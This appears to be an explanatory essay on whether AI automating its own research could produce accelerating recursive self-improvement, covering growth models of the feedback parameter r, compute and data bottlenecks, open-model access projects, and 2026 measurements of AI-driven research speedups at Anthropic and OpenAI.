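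Karpathy's agent did not achieve full RSI, because it improved a much smaller model rather than itself. The process would become recursive only if such discoveries helped someone train a better agent. Some critics said Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods that automatically search for better model designs. He replied that those searches were far weaker, since his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. That is a real difference, although both approaches need a score that a computer can calculate quickly.

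AutoResearch supports the case for many developers by showing that one person with one graphics card can automate a piece of real AI research. Karpathy imagines a community of agents exploring different ideas in parallel. He also expects every frontier lab to adopt the method, with swarms of agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas to larger and larger ones. Outsiders can tune small models cheaply, but testing ideas on the largest ones takes as much compute as the labs have, so a volunteer might make a discovery that only a lab could confirm at full scale.

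### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry is an attempt to pool resources so that outsiders can also build large models. Its organiser, the AI Alliance, is a nonprofit coalition with more than 200 member organisations and LeCun as its chief science advisor. About 30 researchers and partners planned the project in Paris in May 2026. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) argues that countries need models they control, but that people won't use them if they are much worse than the leading ones. Few countries can afford to build a frontier model alone.

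The plan starts with a shared base model. Each participant, perhaps a university or a national AI programme, takes a copy and trains it further on its own data and computers. If the shared model's weights are *w* and the participant's weights after training are *wᵢ*, the participant sends back the difference, *wᵢ − w*. The simplest way to combine the differences is to average them and add the result to *w*. Everyone then receives the new base model and the cycle repeats. This way, a hospital or national archive could contribute what a model learned from its records without handing over the records.

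Averaging alone would be risky, since one participant could send an update that damaged the model or hid a harmful behaviour in it. The project therefore plans to review updates, keep a history of them, and make each one reversible. Reviewers can't understand an update by reading it, just as they can't understand a model that way, so they would have to test what it does.

The organisers' guiding principle, which they call "anti-capture", is that a member should be able to keep its own version of the model even if a partner changes its strategy or business model. They want the technical design, rather than a contract, to guarantee this.

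LeCun believes that a worldwide effort of this kind could surpass the closed models, though this remains a hope. The workshop named data, compute, funding, people and governance as the obstacles, and these cover nearly everything a frontier lab needs. India's BharatGen joined in June, and by the end of September the project had completed its first technical milestone, according to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry Gains Momentum for Sovereign AI During UN General Assembly Week* (2026). The organisers expect the first national and industry models in 2027. If RSI speeds up the leading labs in the meantime, Tapestry will find it harder to catch up.

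### Access without control

Some critics on the left think open models leave the real concentration of power in place. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, compares the open-weights letter with *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed four days later. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make deliberate pacing possible. Scott worries that the two are compatible, and that everyone would use AI while a few companies still owned the strongest systems and helped write the rules for them.

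Scott argues that an open-weight release gives the public a corporate product but no say over the data, the computers, data labelers' working conditions, or how the model is used. Anyone may download the weights, but large companies and government agencies are best able to use them, including for surveillance. Nvidia, which leads the market for AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which lead the market for cloud computing, all signed the letter. Even a fully open model, released with its code and details of its data, would not put any of this under public control.

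Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, reached a similar conclusion in February in *Open Source* (Whittaker, 2026). She accepts that open models are useful, and Signal uses a small one to find faces in photos so that users can blur them. But she thinks the term "open source" brings to AI a reputation for spreading power that it earned with software, which people could run and change without enormous amounts of data and computing. She argues that open models don't reduce large companies' control of those resources, or of the distribution networks that bring AI to users.

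Konwinski and Siegel can agree with much of this, which is why they ask for public compute as well as open weights. LeCun makes almost the same complaint about today's open-weight models in AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI*, saying that "most of the world downloads the result" and almost nobody shapes the process. Tapestry is meant to let more institutions shape it, but it would give control to the participating institutions, not directly to the workers and communities Scott has in mind.

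The other reply is that access is worth having even without control. Hugging Face didn't own GLM 5.2 or have any say in how Zhipu trained it, but nobody could stop Hugging Face from using it in an emergency. The same holds for research, within the limits of compute. If a frontier company could run a million AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, a university with the same weights and a thousandth of the compute could run about a thousand. The university would have far fewer researchers, but it could choose what they worked on.

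## Whether self-improvement would accelerate or fade

Automated researchers would speed up AI research at first. Progress might then keep getting faster, because better software lets the same chips do more research. Or it might slow down, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and each new one takes more work. Chan and colleagues point out that this has happened in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where it has taken many more researchers to keep progress going at the same rate.

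### The growth model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson weigh these effects against each other in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They suppose that AI does all AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Whenever the software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much research, for example by running twice as many AI researchers.

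Let S be the quality of the software and E the total research effort that people and machines have put into it so far. In the model, S is proportional to E^r. The exponent r is the number of times quality doubles when total effort doubles. If r is 2, for example, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good.

To double S once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled in the meantime. The time per doubling therefore changes each round by a factor of

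2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and the doublings come faster and faster. If r is below 1, they come more and more slowly. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| Doubling | Months if r = 1.2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 5.3 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| 3rd | 4.8 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
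| 5th | 3.8 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| All five | 24 | 30 | 59 |

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 89 percent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only about 55 months in total, so the model predicts infinitely good software by then.

No real system could follow the series to its end. By the time a doubling took less than a day, the software would have to be about 70 trillion times as good as at the start, on the same chips. Long before that, training runs and experiments would stop getting shorter, or the software would approach the physical limit of what those chips can do. Forethought expects r to fall as the software nears that limit and to reach zero there. But nobody knows how far away the limit is, and AI could improve enormously before reaching it.

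Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. If full automation cut the time for the first doubling to a month, software would become about 30 times better in the first year with r at 0.7. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the best systems were already improving roughly this fast with the help of new chips and bigger budgets, but these gains would come when AI could already do all the work of an AI researcher.

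### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r using data from when people did the research, by comparing how fast software efficiency improved with how fast research effort grew. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

Forethought draws on such estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The central estimate was 1.4 for computer vision, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. Eth and Davidson raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because efficiency figures don't count new abilities or improvements made after training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips. Both adjustments are judgements, and together they affect the final estimate as much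 as the data do.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured effort by the number of published papers and got central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

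Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort, because a count of language-model papers leaves out ideas borrowed from other areas, such as a design feature of the transformer that came largely from computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's compute spending and staff. From late 2022, its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models tripled each year. If compute accounts for two-thirds of the effort, r is slightly below 1.

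Their next adjustment does more to weaken the case for an explosion. In a software-only explosion, the workforce grows but compute doesn't. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, doubling the workforce alone adds much less than doubling both, and the effective r is a third as large. This lowers the paper-based estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, so the same data can support either an explosion or a slowdown.

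A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a related forecast, complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five lab employees to guess. The reader worried that people would mistake formal presentation for evidence. The same caution applies to the estimates of r, which show that acceleration is a serious possibility but not that it is the likely outcome.

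Ho and Whitfill think experiments would help more than further modelling. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers. Another would test how often a method that works in a small training run also works in a large one. Only a few companies could afford to run the second at full scale, so outsiders may never be able to measure r well without the labs' help.

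### How long each round takes

The model above also assumes that every gain feeds back at once. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks what happens if it doesn't. He starts from the standard equation

dA/dt = kA^p,

where A is capability, t is time and k is a constant. If p is 1, capability grows exponentially. If p is above 1, it reaches infinity on a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The model with r is a special case in which p equals 2 − 1/r, so p and r pass 1 together.

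A new model can't help with research until it has been built. Ord calls the time for one round of self-improvement the "generation time". If this time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so the total by then is also finite, however quickly the gains grow.

Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to infinity. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the first requirement because they add up to 2. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total to be finite. The gains can get smaller from one generation to the next, as long as their total is unlimited. A singularity therefore depends mostly on making the generations shorter.

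He thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Rewriting the instructions and tools around a model may take seconds, but these are only a small part of what makes a model good at research. Improving pretraining takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over from people, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off.

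This makes infinite improvement less of a worry, but improvement could still be very fast. If each generation took a month and doubled the quality of the software, a year would bring a 4,096-fold improvement without any singularity. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speedup would be dangerous, since each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

He also shows how measurements can mislead. Suppose a system gets more reliable until it makes no mistakes on some set of tasks. The average time between its failures goes to infinity, but its success rate only reaches 100 percent, and it may still be unable to do anything outside those tasks. Measurements over a limited period also cannot prove that a singularity is coming, because that depends on how the process behaves beyond that period.

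### Whether gains reproduce

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics. A disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average. Burtsev defines a similar reproduction number for improvements in AI:

R = χa/σ.

Here, *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if R is above 1, and its effects fade if R is below 1.

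In the simple growth model, where AI does all the research and every gain gets through, R equals r. If only half of each gain gets through, R is half of r, so an r of 1.4 would give an R of 0.7. A lab where people take weeks to review AI's discoveries could therefore stay below the threshold even with very capable models.

Burtsev simulates the process with a fixed limit to what current methods can achieve. Progress gets harder as AI approaches the limit, while χ starts at one half and rises towards 1. Each gain takes half a year to feed back. He marks human-level AI (AGI) and superintelligence at 50 and 80 percent of the way to the limit, and then varies only a:

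| Feedback strength a | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates mean little because Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys whose typical answers put AGI around 2050 and, since nobody has measured a, chose its values to produce different patterns. The patterns are more useful. With a at 0.5, R never reaches 1, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years sooner than without feedback. With a at 3, R rises a little above 1 and falls back before AGI. A lab could pass through such a period without noticing, and another lab could advance quickly just by buying more chips while its R stayed below 1.

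Burtsev agrees with Ord that the length of each round matters. If R is 2 and a gain takes half a year to feed back, the effect of an improvement can at most double every half-year, no matter how many researchers the lab has.

Labs can also raise each other's productivity. Suppose two identical labs each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, too low to sustain acceleration alone. If each also gains 0.5 from the other's discoveries, their combined number is 1.2, which is enough to sustain it. In Burtsev's scenario with open exchange, superintelligence arrives 2.8 years after AGI, compared with 6.1 years in his closed-lab scenario. He assumed strong sharing in one scenario and weak sharing in the other, so the comparison illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its strength in practice.

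### The work that stays slow

Until AI can do everything, Amdahl's law limits how much it can speed up the whole. If a fraction f of the work runs s times faster, the whole runs

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Suppose AI makes 80 percent of a lab's work ten times faster. The remaining 20 percent takes as long as before and the faster part now takes 8 percent of the original time, so the total is 28 percent and the lab works about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the lab would never work more than 5 times as fast.

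The limit rises steeply as the slow part shrinks, from 20 times if AI can speed up 95 percent of the work to 100 times if it can speed up 99 percent. The law therefore gives a firm ceiling only while people keep the same tasks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several linked sectors, where discoveries in one help the others and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads quickly enough. But as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest.

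Nathan Lambert expects friction to make AI progress look more linear than exponential. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, written soon after Karpathy released AutoResearch, he accepts that models are becoming central to AI development and that their progress will destabilise societies, but he sees three main causes of this friction.

One argument that self-improvement would fade is that AI can automate only a narrow kind of research. An agent can keep lowering a model's loss on a test set, but that doesn't guarantee people will find the model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many goals at once. According to Lambert, more than 90 percent of the difficulty of training a model well after pretraining is gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He remembers the excitement about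 AutoML (automated machine learning) during his doctorate, but says AutoML never changed what his job involved.

Lambert thinks the biggest problem is that each additional agent helps less than the last. Copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas, and someone has to find useful work for them all. A researcher may do well with three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 good tasks a day, and he expects AI managers to have the same problem. People will also keep competing over budgets. A company may let agents run many small experiments, but it is unlikely to give them billions of dollars' worth of compute without supervision. Lambert doesn't consider this a large obstacle, but he thinks better models will never remove it.

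A reader had already answered part of this argument under an earlier Interconnects post. Forecasts of very large speedups assume AI that beats people at the whole job of AI research, including the judgement Lambert considers so hard to automate. If such AI arrives, it could also work on the gap between a test score and a useful model. Lambert's objection is then mainly about when such AI will arrive. His point about similar copies is stronger, since a million researchers who make the same mistake are worth much less than a million independent ones.

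The prediction of linear progress is hard to test, because whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially over the same period. Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which counts somewhat against Lambert, although loss is the kind of measure he warns about.

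### Whether algorithms can replace compute

Automated researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Economists often describe how well one input can replace another with a formula called constant elasticity of substitution. Let L be research labour and C the compute for experiments, both starting at 1 and equally important. Research output is then

Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is zero or more, adding labour can raise output without limit. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, output can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting level, however much labour is added. This limit is twice the starting level when ρ is −1 and 32 times when ρ is −0.2.

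In that milder case, which Tom Davidson discusses in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, limitless superintelligent labour makes software progress about 30 times as fast. A ceiling like this rules out a singularity, but it would still allow 30 years of progress at today's rate in one year. So sceptics need ρ to be well below zero, not just negative, for the compute limit to keep progress manageable.

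Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. If total research compute is what matters, labour can replace it fairly easily. If researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, each experiment takes more compute as models grow, and extra labour does little to make up for a shortage of experiments.

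Forethought gives several reasons to think researchers could make progress with small experiments. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more tests. Automated researchers could also catch mistakes before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and study each result more thoroughly. Researchers can also use small runs to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

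Those predictions worked for a method OpenAI already had, and a new method may behave differently at full size. Forethought also concedes that past researchers kept getting bigger computers, which let them make easy discoveries at scales nobody had tried. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would lose that source of discoveries, and r could fall well below its historical value.

Training time raises a similar problem, since the largest runs can last three months or more. A lab could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten them. In Forethought's example, training becomes 30 times as efficient, and the lab makes its next run a third as long while putting ten times as much effective compute into the model. A two-month run would take about 20 days. The lab can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Both methods could greatly shorten each generation, but they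 don't remove Ord's minimum.

### Data and experiments in the world

A closed loop also needs training data. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, labs have partly made up for this by training models on their own answers, once those have been checked. Some AI research is just as easy to score, as in AutoResearch.

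In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that even AI research depends on skills nobody has written down, such as choosing promising experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running a huge computing cluster. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained each step of the job, Reed thinks a lab would need months of recordings before it could begin, its first attempt would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. Such delays could stretch an intelligence explosion over several extra years.

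Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for frontier labs, says that building them depends on scarce experts and that rushing the work produces "slop". He has a financial interest in this claim because he sells that expertise, but he also sees where the labs run short of it.

Davidson replies in Transformer that AI could learn to need much less data. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, a tiny fraction of what Waymo's self-driving cars needed, so far better ways of learning must be possible. An AI that found one could move between fields without starting again each time. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move, but those years still add up to far less data than today's models use.

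The sceptics have a stronger case outside software. A program can play millions of games of chess in an afternoon, but a self-driving car has to collect much of its experience on real roads, at a safe speed. Biology experiments have to wait for cells to grow. These delays would hold back much of what people hope to get from advanced AI, but they would do less to slow a loop that only has to write better software. AI might therefore become superhuman at AI research long before it could cure many diseases.

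*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by two METR researchers and seven other economists, presents a set of simple models (METR, 2026). Citing that work, Chan and colleagues conclude that AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

### What r means for policy

If r is well above 1 and compute is only a loose limit, governments would have very little time to react once AI did most of the research, so they would have to pass laws and set up inspections beforehand. Waiting periods would help most here, because they would set a minimum time between generations. Each generation could still be a large jump, however, so a high r also strengthens the case for limits on capability or for a pause. For people who fear concentration of power, it strengthens the case for widening access early.

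If r is well below 1, rivals have a better chance of catching up. A temporary slowdown during the first burst of automated research would then address much of the danger from speed, and a permanent ban would be harder to justify. Letting many developers keep working would also carry less risk of a runaway race.

If r is close to 1, a modest change could decide whether progress accelerates or fades. Slower growth in research compute might be enough, and so might a rule that people must review important results. But estimates of r are much too uncertain for a government to aim for a particular value.

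Whether algorithms can replace compute may matter more than r in choosing how to slow self-improvement. If important discoveries need large experiments, a cap on research compute would work well. If algorithms can replace compute, a lab could keep improving its AI under the cap, and regulators would have to know what its researchers and models were doing.

Some measures make sense whatever r turns out to be. Ord suggests requiring labs to report their generation times, and Chan and colleagues want to know how labs divide their spending among people, experiments and AI researchers. That information would improve the estimates and give some warning if progress started to accelerate. Labs should also test a model before letting it work on its successor, because a faulty grader can pass on its fault whether the next generation takes a week or a year. Protecting a dangerous model's weights also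 makes sense, because thieves can steal them even if the model never helps to build a better one.

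## What has been measured inside AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published some figures on how much of their research AI does, and METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying the same question. The figures range from lines of code to how fast new models improve, and the easiest to collect are the least informative about progress.

### Code and output at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and automatic tools rather than people produced some of the remaining code.

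The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster the work goes. If an engineer used to spend a tenth of the day typing code and now spends none, the whole job goes only about 11 percent faster.

The typical engineer at Anthropic also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its earlier level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it hadn't planned to spend that long on them.

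In March Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The median estimate was about four times as much output with the model. Anthropic finds a large gain plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

A trial METR published in 2025 gives good reason to discount such answers. METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them. It doesn't show that Claude slows anyone down now, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's.

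METR (2026) raised this problem in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. It thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to them.

Anthropic has one measure that doesn't depend on how productive people feel. A Claude model reads records of coding sessions and judges whether the agent did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May. However, the judge may miss the same mistakes as the agent because they come from the same family of models, and the mix of tasks changes as staff learn what Claude can do.

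### Tasks with a clear score

The code-speed test, in which Claude rewrites a program that trains a small AI model, avoids most of these problems because a computer can time the result. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

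The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the program was to begin with, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Its engineers have presumably removed most of the obvious waste from the code they use for frontier models. The test is better evidence that Claude has improved a great deal at this kind of work, since every model starts with the same program.

Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents carry out a research project in AI safety. The question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may eventually have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The lowest expected score was what the weak supervisor achieved alone, and the highest was what the strong model achieved after training on correct answers. The researchers then measured how much of the gap each method closed:

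share recovered = (score − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest).

In roughly a week, two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the lowest and highest scores. The agents closed 97 percent. If the lowest score were 60 and the highest 80, for example, the people would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people. The compute cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour, so a lab could afford to do this for many problems.

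But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is a serious weakness because labs want methods that work on the models they use. Agents that try hundreds of ideas against one score may find methods that suit little beyond that experiment. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and few open questions in AI research have a known best possible score.

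### Choosing the next step

To test research judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in which its researchers, working with Claude on open-ended problems, had taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then decided whether the researcher or the model had made the better choice. In November 2025 the best model won 51 percent of these comparisons. By April 2026 Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

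These were all moments where the person had chosen badly. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the person's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. At those rates, a model would win most comparisons only if more than about two-thirds of the researchers' choices were weak, and Anthropic's researchers presumably do better than that. So the test is good evidence that Claude can help a researcher who is stuck and that its judgement is improving, but not that it could replace the researcher.

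The August 2026 experiment used questions from NeurIPS papers to test agents' judgement over whole projects, and the agents did badly. Salvaggio uses this result against the idea of a closed loop. The scientists who graded the agents had written papers on the same questions and may have judged approaches unlike their own too harshly. Still, the result fits Anthropic's, since a model can often suggest a good next step but fail to detect, fifty steps later, that the whole approach is wrong.

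Anthropic replies that great ideas are rare in AI research, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, Claude can speed up research a lot without good judgement of its own, as long as people keep supplying it. That is an argument for rapid progress with people still involved.

### OpenAI's research agents

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) measures how much OpenAI's research staff use coding agents. By mid-August, the agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. Running time measures effort, so a night an agent spends on an unworkable idea counts as much as a night that leads to a discovery.

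OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that they also had much more compute, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI. Smaller but perhaps more persuasive evidence is that posts had declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and that one team had stopped holding office hours because attendance had fallen so far. People seem to have been getting useful answers from the agents instead.

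In November, OpenAI followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs but 25 percent of those involving writing code to serve models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents, while OpenAI maintained that "humans are still central to AI development".

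These success rates cover real work, which makes them more informative than most benchmarks. But researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The success rate will rise if researchers learn to hand over only suitable tasks, even if the agents don't improve, and it may fall as the agents improve if researchers start assigning harder tasks. In the September report, another AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out uncertain cases, which overstates the agents' success rate if those cases tend to be failures.

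The 46 percent success rate is the rate at which agents complete individual tasks, not the share of research that AI does. Most projects consist of many tasks that depend on one another. If a project needed five tasks in a row, and agents had an independent 46 percent chance of succeeding at each, they would finish the project without help only about 2 percent of the time. The real figure may be higher, because agents can retry and correct themselves. But longer tasks do seem to need human help. According to the September report, someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

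### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked there, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free during the work.

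The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
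| Anthropic's models, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models now do so well on many of the tests that there is little room left to measure improvement.

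METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Reinforcement learning, rather than coding agents, might explain why Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak then to have been the cause. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

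Anthropic's own statements give this some support for the early part of the period. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the large improvement that came with Mythos Preview, quotes the company, which had interviewed the people involved, as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". METR's 80 percent refers to the acceleration in October, so both claims can be true if AI became the main cause during the summer. Amodei's account also fits that explanation. But outsiders can't confirm it, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing AI was now the main cause.

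### How much faster the researchers are working

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than twofold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Models improve partly because labs use more compute to train them and partly because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each used to account for half of the progress, and compute is still growing at its old rate. Algorithms would then have to improve 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.

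If labour and compute for experiments matter equally in algorithms research, so that output is proportional to √(labour × compute), tripling output without more chips takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra puts the increase at roughly 4 to 9 times, then raises it to perhaps 10 because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI now speeds them up about 12 times.

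The match is less impressive than it looks, because self-reports are unreliable and Cotra calls her own estimate very uncertain. Her estimate also depends heavily on the speedup she starts from. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, the same assumptions give a roughly threefold increase in labour. That would still be a large change in how the company works.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson considers what the assessment implies for the feedback loop. He divides the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The first link now looks much stronger to him. The second looks somewhat stronger, because progress has doubled without faster growth in compute, though a shortage of chips for experiments could still become a problem later. He has raised his estimate of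 the third only a little. He concludes that AI will probably automate its own research sooner than he had thought, but that progress might or might not keep accelerating after that.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

The other main evidence of acceleration is the record of pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November. Cotra and Denain place the start of the sevenfold acceleration in February 2026.

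The record shows how quickly the models improved at predicting text, but not who or what was responsible. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from the stages after pretraining. A company that neglects pretraining and then returns to it would produce the same sudden change, even if AI did none of the research.

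gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that this is the explanation to beat. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply all the delayed improvements in quick succession, with more chips than before. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks METR should have discussed it.

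The measurement may also have problems. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the comparison may not account for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

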